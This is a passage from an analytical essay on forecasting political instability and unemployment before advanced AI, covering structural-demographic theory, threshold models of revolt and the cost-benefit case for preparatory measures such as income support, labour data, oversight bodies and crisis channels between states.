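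In the paper's matched sample, 87% of the cases in the riskiest tenth became unstable. The figure is so high because outbreaks of instability made up a quarter of that sample, compared with about one in fifty cases in the real world.

### Whether the model kept working

*The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) found that the model predicted instability best in 1995–2004, the years Goldstone's team had used for their test, and relatively poorly afterwards. The Arab uprisings that began in 2010 took place in autocracies, which the model generally rates as safer, but they don't fully explain the decline. The paper found similar problems with models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time. A model that passes a test on one decade's data may therefore predict the next decade poorly.

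Newer systems update their forecasts much more often. VIEWS, run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. Much of the accuracy of such systems comes from the fact that a country at war this month will probably still be at war next month. It is harder to predict an outbreak in a country with no recent violence, which the economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call the "hard problem". They found that changes in the topics newspapers cover give some warning even there, but many of the alarms are false. A violent political breakdown in a rich democracy would be an especially difficult case.

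### Turchin's forecast for the 2010s

Peter Turchin tries to measure vulnerability over decades instead of predicting particular outbreaks. He uses structural-demographic theory. Jack Goldstone, who was also lead author on the instability model, developed it to explain early modern revolutions. According to the theory, instability comes from three slow pressures: falling living standards, too many people competing for elite positions, and a weak state. The event that sets off the violence may be unpredictable.

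Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, explain how Turchin combines these pressures into an index of political stress:

stress = popular distress × elite competition × state weakness

Popular distress rises when wages fall relative to GDP per person, and when more of the population lives in cities or is in its twenties. State weakness is measured as public debt as a share of GDP, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government. If debt rises from 60% to 100% of GDP and distrust from 70% to 80%, state weakness rises from 0.42 to 0.80. The index nearly doubles if the other two pressures stay the same.

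Elite competition is more complicated. Let *e* be the number of elites per person in the population, *s* the number of government jobs per person, *w* the wage relative to GDP per person, and λ the share of the population that works. Elites divide whatever output is left after wages, so each receives (1 − λ*w*)/*e* relative to GDP per person. The index multiplies the inverse of this income by the number of elites per government job, *e*/*s*, which gives:

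elite competition = *e*² / (*s*(1 − λ*w*))

Doubling the number of elites therefore quadruples elite competition. Turchin calculated the number of elites from an equation rather than counting them. In the equation, the number grows whenever relative wages fall below a certain level, because business owners then keep more of the economy's output and more people become rich. The same wage data affect two of the index's three parts, so an error in them could distort both.

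In 2010 Turchin wrote in *Nature* that the next decade was "likely to be a period of growing instability" in the United States and western Europe. *Time* reported that he also found turmoil in America about every 50 years between 1870 and 1970, which would put the next peak around 2020. Turchin and Korotayev say the forecast relied on the stress index, not on this cycle.

One forecast of political upheaval was scored by counting riots and anti-government demonstrations of at least 100 people, using an international archive of news reports. In the United States and Britain, the yearly numbers rose about tenfold after 2010, and they also rose in France, Italy and Spain. The data ended in 2018, so the count didn't include the protests after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020 or the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

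Turchin deserves credit for predicting a rise when unrest had been falling for decades. But he helped score his own forecast, and he had not said in advance how large an increase would count as a success or how likely he thought it was. Unrest was also very low in 2010, so even a return to ordinary levels would have looked like growing instability. Most of the American events were peaceful, with demonstrations about five times as common as riots, and a country where people demonstrate more is not necessarily less able to settle its conflicts.

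Another weakness of the data is that news archives can record more protests just because reporters notice more of them. Turchin and Korotayev checked their source against an independent database of American violence and found similar broad trends, but the comparison ends in 2010, just before the decade whose forecast they were assessing.

It is also unclear whether the theory explains the increase. Turchin and Korotayev had full models only for the United States and Britain, yet unrest rose at about the same time in all five countries. The 2008 financial crisis and the spread of smartphones affected all of them, and could have increased unrest even without a surplus of elites. Suppose someone gave the theory a 30% chance of being right, and thought unrest was 90% likely to rise if it was right and 50% likely if it was wrong. The successful forecast should then raise their confidence only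 to about 44%.

Turchin and Korotayev point to about twenty historical cases as further support, including the English Civil War and the French Revolution. Nearly all are countries that had a crisis. To find out how often high stress leads to a crisis, researchers would also need to examine countries that had high stress and stayed calm. Japan's public debt, for example, is more than twice its GDP, and the country has had little unrest. Turchin and Korotayev say that each country needs its own model. This is reasonable, but building a separate model for each country also gives researchers more freedom to make the theory fit.

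### Hidden discontent

Revolutions often surprise observers and even the people who lead them. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) reports that a CIA study described Iran as an island of stability in September 1977, 16 months before the shah fled. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who would soon replace the shah, privately told associates that the shah would survive. Early in 1917, in Switzerland, Lenin predicted that people his age would die before revolution came to Russia, but it began within weeks.

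Kuran's explanation is that people who dislike their government often pretend to support it, which he calls preference falsification. In his model, people gain friends and avoid punishment by publicly supporting the side that seems popular, but they also dislike lying about their views. As the opposition grows, joining it becomes more rewarding. Those who hate the government most switch first, because they find pretending hardest. Each person who switches makes it safer for others to follow, and a government that seemed to have overwhelming support can lose it within weeks.

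The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) had already described such decisions in terms of thresholds. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join a riot or protest before that person will. One reason people wait for others to join is that each rioter is less likely to be arrested in a larger crowd.

Suppose each of ten people will protest once they see a certain number of others protesting, and these thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The person with a threshold of 0 protests alone, and nobody joins because everyone else needs to see at least two protesters. Now suppose one of the people with a threshold of 2 becomes slightly braver and needs to see only one. That person joins, which makes two protesters, so the other person with a threshold of 2 joins as well. The person with a threshold of 3 follows, and eventually all ten are protesting. The average threshold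 has fallen only from 4.6 to 4.5, a change that a pollster would probably miss even if everyone answered honestly.

The same example shows how someone could recognise a vulnerability without being able to predict the event. In the original group, if any of the other nine people joined by accident, there would be two protesters and everyone else would follow. If there is a 1% chance of such an accident each day, the chance of a mass protest within a year is about 97%, but nobody can predict the day. In a group where everyone else had a threshold of 5, a single accident would not lead anyone else to join. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (Slee, 2012) makes the related point that small differences in thresholds can decide whether everyone joins or hardly anyone does.

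Simulations support the logic of Kuran's argument. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) describes a computer model of his theory that, after some refinements, produced rare but sweeping collapses. The model shows that hidden discontent could cause such collapses, but not that it caused any particular revolution. Macy and Evtushenko note that researchers have used threshold models and related ideas to explain events as different as the Soviet collapse, school shootings and failed share offerings. A theory that can explain so many surprises afterwards needs a measure of hidden opinion taken before the event.

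Survey researchers can estimate private support for a president with a list experiment. They show one group a list of three politicians and ask how many they support, without asking which ones. A second group sees the same list with the president added. If the first group supports 1.2 politicians on average and the second 1.9, about 70% of people support the president, and nobody has had to say directly whether they do. Timothy Frye and colleagues used this method in Russia in 2015 and estimated that about 80% of Russians supported Vladimir Putin, only slightly fewer than said so when asked directly. The method is imprecise, and it measures opinions rather than people's thresholds for joining a protest, but it could show that a government's support is mostly pretence.

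*Now out of Never*, first published in 1991, applies Kuran's theory to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, but there is another explanation for why that revolution was so surprising. Eastern Europeans had risen against their governments before, and troops had stopped them. The greater surprise in 1989 may have been that most of the governments, unlike China's in June, did not use force. If so, forecasters should have paid more attention to whether rulers would order troops to shoot and whether the troops would obey.

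Hidden discontent should matter less in democracies, where people can vote in secret and criticise the government without going to prison. But *Preference Falsification* (Sunstein, 2025) includes the elections of Barack Obama and Donald Trump among the surprises that hidden preferences help to explain. Opposition to AI in the United States is mostly open, since Americans readily tell pollsters they are worried about it. Opposition may be better hidden inside companies, where an employee who thinks she will lose her job to an AI tool has a reason to praise it to her manager.

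### When no past case includes advanced AI

All these methods rely on past relationships, which advanced AI could change. In Rubin's (2011) simulations of protest, for example, more centralised governments experienced less institutional change when people could communicate only with those close to them in the network, but more when people could reach others much further away. A forecaster who had learned the first pattern would have got the effect of centralisation backwards after technology improved communication.

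AI could similarly make Turchin's equation for the number of elites less accurate. In that equation, low wages increase owners' profits, which allows more people to rise into the elite. If AI lowered wages but also closed off careers in law or finance, fewer people might rise, though many graduates would still expect to. The equation doesn't distinguish people who have joined the elite from those who trained for it but didn't get in, who might be angrier.

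A more basic limitation of the instability model is that few of its 141 episodes come from rich democracies. Those few include France's change of regime in 1958 and the violence in Northern Ireland from 1971. None of the 141 took place in a country where software was replacing office workers. The model is therefore little help in estimating how much job losses would raise the risk in the United States or Germany. Its finding about factional politics is probably more useful, because it doesn't depend on why the blocs are fighting.

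The novelty of advanced AI makes estimates of the risk of instability less certain, but doesn't by itself show that the risk is higher. Its effect on the average estimate depends on how a forecaster thinks the estimate could be wrong. Suppose the annual risk would normally be 2%. If AI is equally likely to divide that risk by three or multiply it by three, the average risk becomes about 3.3%. If AI is equally likely to raise or lower it by one percentage point, the average stays at 2%. Past cases can't show which assumption is better, so a forecaster should state the assumption along with the number.

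Sarma and colleagues point out that no forecast of AGI has resolved yet, so nobody can check how accurate the forecasters are. Forecasts of unemployment and unrest are easier to check because governments publish job figures every month and reporters count protests. Someone who has forecast unemployment and unrest well for several years has earned some trust, but their record may stop being a good guide if AI suddenly changes the economy.

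### Forecasts of unemployment and unrest

The wording of a forecast determines what anyone can learn from it. Half the economists in The Wall Street Journal's poll expected AI to have no net effect on jobs, but someone who expected ten million people to lose their jobs and ten million to find new ones could have given the same answer. The poll therefore doesn't show whether those economists expected a calm transition.

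Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10 to 20% within one to five years. Because "could" is compatible with almost any probability, unemployment of 5% in 2030 would not prove him wrong. A recession might also cause 10% unemployment, so reaching that level would not be enough to confirm his warning. Since monthly records began in 1948, the American rate has reached 10% in three periods: 1982–83, 2009 and 2020. If such periods come at random about once every 26 years, the chance of another within five years is about 18% even without AI.

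A better forecast would give one probability that unemployment will reach 10% in any month before June 2030, and another that it will rise much more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. Comparing the two groups of occupations would help distinguish the effects of AI from those of a general recession, though it would not establish what caused the losses.

Forecasts of unrest are harder to word. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published by Kokotajlo and four co-authors in April 2025, describes 10,000 people protesting against AI in Washington in late 2026. This is specific enough to check, but a scenario is one possible course of events, so it doesn't show how likely its authors thought such a protest was. Crowd size is also an imperfect measure of upheaval, since a protest of 4,000 would still be a sign of serious opposition, while a peaceful march of 100,000 would not make the country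 any less stable.

Even a precise probability may be of little use to an official. Sarma and colleagues note that she can know an event has a 20% chance of happening without knowing whether a particular policy would change that chance, and they recommend asking how forecasts depend on what governments do. For example, a forecaster could estimate the probability that threats against local officials will double over the next two years if councils publish their agreements with data-centre developers, and the probability if councils keep those agreements secret.

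## Whether uncertainty is a reason to prepare

Governments can decide whether to prepare for upheaval before advanced AI without knowing when the upheaval will come, but they need a rough idea of the risk, the cost of preparing and how long it would take. Supporters and opponents of preparation both often treat uncertainty as a reason for their position.

The argument for preparing has five premises:

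1. Severe upheaval before advanced AI is possible.
2. Nobody knows how likely it is or what form it would take.
3. Some measures would reduce the harm.
4. Those measures take time to put in place.
5. They cost less than the harm they would prevent on average.

If all five premises are true, governments should start preparing before they know whether an upheaval is coming. The second premise mainly rules out waiting for certainty. It matters less to the argument than people tend to assume, because the case for acting could be just as strong if everyone knew the risk exactly.

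Some of these upheavals happen fairly often, which answers the fair objection that the first premise is too easy to meet because almost anything is possible. If the rate since 1948 continues, American unemployment has about a one-in-three chance of reaching 10% in any decade, with or without AI. But American democracy survived all three earlier periods of such high unemployment, so the premise is much better supported for disruption than for destabilisation.

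### What waiting is worth

Suppose an upheaval has a 5% chance of happening and would do 100 units of harm, so the expected harm is 5 units. Suppose also that a measure costing the equivalent of 0.5 units would reduce the harm by a fifth. It would prevent 1 unit of harm on average, for a net benefit of 0.5 units. If the chance of upheaval were only 1%, the measure would prevent 0.2 units on average, which is less than its cost. It breaks even when the chance is 2.5%.

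Now suppose nobody knows the chance, but 1% and 9% seem equally likely. The average is still 5%, and the measure still prevents 1.0 on average, so the decision stays the same. Uncertainty would strengthen or weaken the case for the measure only if it changed the average, as it would if AI seemed as likely to triple a risk as to divide it by three.

Uncertainty matters more if the government can learn more before it decides. Suppose it can pay 0.1 for monitoring that reveals whether the true chance is 1% or 9%, and then buy the measure only if the chance is 9%. The table shows what each plan is worth after all costs.

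| Plan | If the chance is 1% | If the chance is 9% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | −0.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Monitor first, and late action works fully | −0.1 | 1.2 | 0.55 |
| Monitor first, and late action works half as well | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Waiting is slightly better than acting now if the measure works just as well later. This advantage comes from option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that option value can justify delaying an irreversible decision, such as whether to build on wild land. But if late action is half as effective, waiting is much worse. In this example, waiting is better only if late action is at least 94% as effective as acting now.

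Monitoring is also never this reliable. If it were right 80% of the time, about as often as Goldstone's instability model was on its matched sample, waiting would be worth 0.39, which is less than acting at once even if late action worked fully.

A government can also do part of the work early. Suppose it spends 0.05 on drafting a law and building the computer system, and pays the other 0.45 only if monitoring shows that the chance is 9%. If this early work keeps the measure fully effective, the plan is worth 0.525, more than acting now and far more than waiting unprepared.

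In the example, a harm of 100 is exactly ten times as bad as a harm of 10. If the larger harm would leave a country unable to handle the next crisis, it is more than ten times as bad, and the government should pay more to avoid it. People buy home insurance for a similar reason. On average they pay more in premiums than they get back, but losing a house without insurance would ruin them.

### Whether uncertainty is reassuring

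The economist Tyler Cowen draws nearly the opposite lesson from uncertainty. In his 2023 essay *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, he argues that most people alive today have never known radical technological change, and points out that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels. He considers human extinction from AI a distant possibility, like every other specific future, and concludes that "we should take the plunge". The blogger Scott Alexander quotes the essay at length and attacks it in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten.

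Scott Alexander accuses Tyler Cowen of reasoning that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He then considers three ways to rescue the argument. The first is that inventions have rarely threatened humanity, so the risk is low unless someone gives strong evidence otherwise. Alexander replies that more intelligent human species have tended to replace their predecessors, so a different comparison gives a different answer. The second is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes and therefore has a 1% chance. But people can divide the future into as many outcomes as they like, and those outcomes need not be equally likely. The third is that a risk counts as zero until someone proves it exists, which is how some doctors reasoned when they dismissed human-to-human spread of the new coronavirus for lack of evidence.

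Alexander is right that uncertainty alone can't make a risk small. In the worked example, someone who opposes the measure has to argue that the chance of upheaval is below 2.5%, and "nobody knows" doesn't support that claim. But his own rule, that a person who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, is doubtful. Someone who knew nothing about the next decade's worst crisis would have to give 50% each to war, mass unemployment and a pandemic, although at most one of them can be the worst. Alexander criticizes counting outcomes for much the same mistake.

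Uncertainty should also make optimists less confident. A reader commenting on *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* wrote that radical uncertainty would make the optimists more pessimistic and the pessimists more optimistic. In any case, Cowen and Balwit (2025), in *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?*, predict both an age of flourishing and a crisis about what it means to be a person.

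Alexander doesn't consider a better version of Cowen's argument. If nobody could have predicted the effects of the printing press, nobody could have predicted the effects of restricting it either. Some of the harms of restrictions are nearly certain, while their benefits depend on a forecast. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen 2023) describes a similar position, that people worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state because of a risk that is far from certain. This argument is a serious objection to banning a technology, but a weak objection to preparations such as collecting better unemployment figures.

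### Acting too early or too late

The third premise, that some measures would reduce the harm, is vulnerable to a dilemma that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can easily change its course but don't know what problems it will cause. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century British royal commission, which thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Preparing for that problem by tarring the roads would have done nothing about traffic deaths.

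Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, applies similar reasoning to superintelligence in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*. He thinks that anyone who writes detailed policy for superintelligent systems today will probably miss the point, because nobody knows what those systems will be like or how capable governments will be when the systems arrive. But he also thinks human-level AI could disrupt labour markets, set countries with access to it against those without, and leave legislators unable to keep up. Governments would then have to make their most important decisions about AI in a panic. He therefore wants people to protect the conditions for good policy now and settle the details later.

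Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. If a government finds that it prepared for the wrong problem, it can easily stop collecting a set of statistics, but it would struggle to reopen an industry it has closed. The dilemma is therefore strongest against large, permanent measures, and it doesn't refute the third premise for small, reversible ones.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) worry more about acting late. They think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century, and that it could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. At ten times the historical speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that the American government would have chosen a much riskier course if forced to decide within a day.

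MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that by the time people are sure an intelligence explosion is coming, it will be too late to prepare. They call this the "evidence dilemma" and compare waiting for certainty to buying home insurance after seeing smoke. They also argue that much preparation wastes little if it turns out to be unnecessary, and give the example of "if-then commitments", which require a company or government to act only after a specified warning sign. The plan to draft a law early and fund it later works the same way.

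MacAskill and Moorhouse also think some work should wait, such as searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far faster. They consider early work worthwhile when the problem will arrive before AI can help with it, when a treaty or training programme takes years, or when an opportunity will disappear. Upheaval before AGI meets the first condition almost by definition. But their argument assumes very fast change later. If AI spreads slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, governments will have more time to learn from mistakes, and waiting will more often be worthwhile for its option value.

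The fourth premise is that preparation takes time. The best objection to it is that governments can move quickly in a crisis and will know more by then. The political scientist Andrew Hall argues in Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* that the real backlash against AI has not started yet. Saunders reports in *AIPolitics 15* that Hall has some sympathy for waiting for the crisis.

American unemployment insurance offers evidence both for and against preparing in advance. Congress created it in 1935, six years after the 1929 crash, and nearly every state paid its first benefits in 1938 or later. In March 2020, Congress expanded it within weeks of the pandemic's arrival. But many state computer systems were too old to set benefits at a larger percentage of each worker's wages, so Congress added a flat $600 a week for everyone. Most eligible workers then received more than they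 had earned at work, while many others waited weeks for a first payment. Governments can pass a law quickly, but they have to carry it out with the administrative systems they already have.

The time available may also depend on elections. Leicht (2026), in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, expected a brief opportunity for American legislation after the November midterms, once members of Congress no longer wanted to campaign on the issue and felt they had to do something. He thought presidential candidates would end this opportunity from about late 2027, because a bipartisan compromise would deprive them of something to fight over. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht adds that political support for action is growing before anyone has a policy platform for it. If so, legislators may adopt whatever proposal is ready, which is a good reason to prepare sound ones, though not necessarily to pass a law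 in that period. Leicht himself fears that the result could be a poor law, since the main motive would be to do something.

### Precautions that carry risks

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticises the precautionary principle, under which governments should act against a possible harm without waiting for proof. He argues that a strong version of the principle forbids everything, because precautions carry risks too. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, many Americans drove instead of flying. Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this led to about 1,500 additional road deaths within a year.

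Leicht gives an economic example in the ChinaTalk interview *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*. He says that Germany made workers so hard to dismiss that firms became reluctant to hire, few new companies grew large, and carmakers adapted slowly to electric vehicles. If a protected firm then fails, its workers lose their jobs anyway. He probably blames the rules too much, since high energy prices and Chinese competition have also hurt German carmakers. Germany's efforts to protect jobs have also had successes. In 2009 its output fell by more than 5%, but unemployment barely rose, partly because the state subsidised the wages of people working shorter hours.

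That subsidy worked because demand for German cars and machinery soon recovered. It would have been much less useful if software had permanently replaced the workers, because it would have paid them to stay in jobs with no future. So a precaution that works well in one kind of crisis can be wasteful in another.

Sunstein's point seriously challenges the fifth premise, because an estimate of a measure's cost has to include the risks it creates. In the worked example, if the measure had a 1% chance of causing a separate harm of 60, its expected cost would rise from 0.5 to 1.1 and the government should reject it. But the point applies equally to doing nothing, which also carries risks. Sunstein also accepts special care against catastrophes and has argued that it can be worth paying to keep options open when a loss would be irreversible.

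### Adapting to AI and controlling it

Some precautions restrict AI, and others change the society around it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities developers create and how they spread. It compares adaptation to building flood defences rather than cutting carbon emissions.

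Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps. Someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, this causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Adaptation can reduce the risk at the last three steps. Suppose a criminal tries to trick a weapons manufacturer's staff into revealing secrets by sending them convincing emails written with AI. The company could avoid the attack by making its employees' contact details harder to find. It could defend itself by training them to recognise such emails and requiring a second person to approve access to sensitive files. It could also limit the damage from a successful theft by keeping some false documents on its servers, so that a buyer of the stolen files wouldn't know which designs to trust.

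The case for adaptation rests partly on the falling cost of training AI models. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 took at least $4.6 million of computing, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed it could offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As a given capability becomes cheaper, more people can build it, and a government that relied on controlling developers would have to watch ever smaller groups. Bernardi and colleagues still want adaptation to complement restrictions rather than replace them. They offer their examples to help people think of measures and do not claim that those measures work, so the paper supports the third premise only in general terms.

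Adaptation also partly avoids a conflict between controlling AI and distributing it widely, which Barak describes in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*. Some dangers call for more control, such as letting only governments and trusted companies use the best models or restricting open models, while others call for wider distribution, so that no small group has abilities that everyone else lacks. If a government responded to a terrorist attack by reserving the best models for its security agencies, it might stop the next attacker, but journalists and courts would find it harder to check what the agencies were doing. MacAskill and Moorhouse see the same conflict in proposals for a single AGI project, which could reduce reckless competition but would concentrate power.

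Barak doesn't think either extreme would end well, and he wants narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks. On cybersecurity he leans towards distributing AI widely, because it could give a small hospital the round-the-clock security it can't afford today. For biological weapons, he sees restrictions on models as a way to allow time for other defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and developing vaccines faster, which would also help against natural pandemics. His employer, OpenAI, earns money by distributing its models widely, but the conflict he describes doesn't depend on which balance he prefers.

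Some adaptation measures also involve control. One example Bernardi and colleagues give is checking that social media users are human. This could make it harder to flood an election with fake accounts, but it could also help a government identify its critics. Whether it did would depend on who held the records and what the law let them do.

A pause in AI development would be a much stronger form of control, and some of its supporters hope it would give society time to adapt. Barak doubts that governments would use the time well. They responded quickly to Covid but slowly to climate change, and he suspects that the dangers of AI may look more like climate change, with harm that is gradual, widespread and politically disputed. His comparison is a useful warning about the fourth premise, because even though preparation takes time, having time doesn't ensure that anyone will prepare.

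### Whether the effort should go to advanced AI itself

A measure can be worth more than it costs and still be a poor use of money. The measure in the worked example prevents two units of harm for every unit spent. If research on keeping advanced AI under control prevented five, a foundation choosing between them should fund the research. This may be the hardest objection for people whose main concern is superintelligence, because someone can accept all five premises and still deny that the conclusion applies to them.

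Forethought replies that people working today have unusual leverage over the first changes AI brings, because only they can work on those changes, whereas later researchers will also be able to work on later ones. Near-term events are also easier to predict, and more people will probably be paying attention to AI in future. Later problems may attract enormous amounts of AI labour, which could make today's human work on them insignificant. Forethought suggests using this leverage either to improve how an early change turns out or to alter the order in which changes arrive, for example by speeding up coordination tools so that they come before superintelligence.

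This argument is strongest where little work is going on. By late 2026, many Americans were already arguing about data centres and AI's effect on jobs, so one more person in those debates might make little difference. Far fewer people were working out how two governments should tell each other about an escaped AI agent. Forethought's argument also supports early work only if the effects of that work last long enough to influence what comes later, so it doesn't support a programme that the next government will abolish.

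Concern about one danger may not reduce concern about another. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports experiments in which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi exposed people to stories about existential risk from AI. Among 10,800 American and British participants, the stories increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about more immediate harms. But the experiments measured public opinion, and they didn't test whether attention to immediate harms reduces concern about catastrophe. A researcher who spends a year on unemployment insurance can't spend that year on AI safety. The conflict is smaller for governments, which already employ labour economists who couldn't do technical safety research.

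The best measures for a government may be ones that help with both social upheaval and the dangers of advanced AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour measures that improve decisions in general, because these might help even with problems nobody has thought of. For example, they want civil servants in sensitive posts to be able to use the most powerful models, which existing rules often prevent. Such access would help whether the next emergency was a wave of lay-offs or a dangerous AI system.

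### Four measures in four futures

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND developed a method for choosing policies when people cannot agree on probabilities. They test each policy in a large number of simulated futures and look for a robust one, meaning one that does acceptably well in most of those futures, even if it is the best in none.

A more robust policy can do worse on average than a less robust one. Suppose one policy gains 10 in fast-changing futures and loses 8 in slow ones, while another gains 3 in both. The second is more robust, but the first is better on average for anyone who thinks fast change is more than 61% likely. The comparison also depends on which futures the analyst includes.

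The table compares four measures across Forethought's three paths and the slow change that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The entries are rough judgements of how useful each measure would be before AGI, not estimates from a model.

| Measure | Silent intelligence explosion | Turbocharged economy | Epistemics first | Slow change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic income support | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
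| Better labour data | Low | High | Moderate | High |
| Stronger oversight bodies | Moderate | High | High | Moderate |
| Crisis channels between states | High | High | Moderate | Moderate |

Automatic income support grows when unemployment rises and shrinks when it falls, without a new vote each time. *The Coming AI Backlash*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, recommends income support for displaced workers, along with taxes that capture some of AI's productivity gains, partly to stop the backlash from growing. Such support would be most valuable on the turbocharged path. It would do little on the silent one, where few people lose their jobs before AGI arrives, but it would still help during ordinary recessions in the other two futures.

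The cost of a false alarm depends on how the policy is designed. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending money to nearly everyone whenever average unemployment over three months rose half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. Her plan would have cost 0.7% of GDP in its first year, which is now more than $200 billion. Unemployment reached that trigger in the summer of 2024, and no recession followed. Extending benefits for the unemployed would cost much less. Supporting an extra 1% of the workforce, or 1.7 million people, for 26 weeks at $450 a week would cost about $20 billion, and much less if most of them soon found jobs.

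But unemployment insurance generally requires a record of previous work, so it would miss young people who never get a first job, the group for whom the evidence of harm is strongest so far. Leicht tentatively supports subsidising firms that hire them, although he worries that this could preserve jobs that no longer make sense. Any scheme would also need funding that doesn't shrink when wages do. Taxes on the growth that Barak expects from AI could provide it. Leicht wants legislators to settle how to fund expandable safety nets while they still have time to negotiate.

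Better labour data is the cheapest of the four measures. In his ChinaTalk interview, Leicht says that AI companies know far more than governments about whether customers use AI to assist workers or to do whole jobs without them. A government might encourage firms to adopt AI quickly to stay competitive if it mainly assists workers, but might prefer to slow adoption if it mainly replaces them. Anthropic publishes some of its data, but this covers only its own customers, and other companies' figures aren't comparable.

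Ordinary surveys are also too small to track the people most at risk. If young workers in exposed occupations make up 1.6% of employment, a monthly survey of 60,000 workers would include about 960 of them. Chance alone could move that number by about 6% in either direction, enough to hide a 5% fall in their employment. Payroll and tax records cover millions of people and would solve this problem, though governments would have to protect workers' privacy. Governments would also need to start early, because they can't collect figures for the years before a change after it has happened. Even perfect data doesn't prevent harm by itself, so it is most useful to a government that has already prepared a response to worsening employment.

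Strengthening oversight means giving courts, legislatures, auditors and independent media the money, legal powers and AI tools to examine what governments and companies are doing. Barak worries that legislatures and courts are adopting AI more slowly than the executive they are supposed to check. He thinks AI could be an excellent monitor. It can read every document, so officials couldn't hide wrongdoing in large volumes of paperwork. An agency could also erase the AI's memory afterwards, which might make it safer to show it secrets. This measure best reconciles control with distribution, because it spreads the ability to check power without giving everyone dangerous capabilities. It could help even on the silent path if inspectors had access to AI laboratories before a breakthrough.

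An oversight body could come to depend on the company it oversees for AI tools, or a future government could use the body's powers against opponents. Several independent bodies would be harder to capture than one, but they can still lose their funding. In 1995, the US Congress stopped funding its own technology advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment, to save about $20 million a year.

Crisis channels let governments contact each other quickly during an emergency. In 1962 American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's long messages about the missiles in Cuba. The American and Soviet governments set up a direct line the following year. A similar line between the United States and China could help a leader check whether a cyberattack was deliberate or a video of a general announcing war was genuine. It would cost almost nothing and be most valuable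 if AI advanced suddenly, when leaders would have little time to find out what was happening.

A communication channel is useful only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular exchanges and exercises before a crisis might make a refusal less likely, but they wouldn't guarantee an answer.

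A channel also doesn't stop a state from breaking its promises once it is stronger. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest using the present uncertainty to make such promises more attractive. While neither the United States nor China knows who will reach superintelligence first, each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it. They could therefore agree in advance that the winner will share the benefits and respect the loser's sovereignty. Uncertainty gives both sides a reason to sign, but it will be gone by the time the winner has to keep its word. The agreement would therefore need inspections or shared control of key equipment to make it hard to break, and the two governments would have to negotiate these while neither was clearly ahead.

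## Whether anticipation slides into pessimism

Officials who plan for upheaval have to spend time imagining harm, and some critics think this turns them into pessimists. Pessimists expect things to go badly, but they can still prepare, unlike fatalists, who have no reason to because they believe nothing anyone does will make a difference.

Critics who complain of pessimism may worry that thinking about dangers makes them seem more likely than they are, that frightened people give up, that warnings help cause what they describe, or that leaders use fear to gain power. The first is a problem even if nobody else hears the forecast. The other three depend on how people react to it, so they can be problems even when the forecast is accurate.

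### Why a list of dangers exaggerates them

In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. Students who judged natural causes as a single category put the probability at 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. Splitting unnatural causes into accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes raised the total from 32% to 53%.

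Tversky and Koehler explained this with support theory. On this theory, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and each description brings a certain amount of evidence to mind, called its support. If *s*(*A*) is the support for one description and *s*(*B*) the support for its alternative, then:

judged probability of *A* = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

Unpacking a description into its parts usually increases its support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes others more vivid. Suppose an official's support is 2 for "serious upheaval within ten years" and 8 for "no serious upheaval", so she gives upheaval a 20% chance. If a consultant then splits upheaval into job losses, riots and a financial crash, and her support for the three adds up to 4, she will give upheaval a 4/12, or 33%, chance.

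This is a different mistake from the one that makes a detailed story like Barak's convincing. Adding an event to a story should lower the story's probability, but listing the ways something could happen should leave its probability unchanged. A list like Kokotajlo's, with 47 entries, can therefore make an outcome seem more likely than it is, even if every entry is reasonable.

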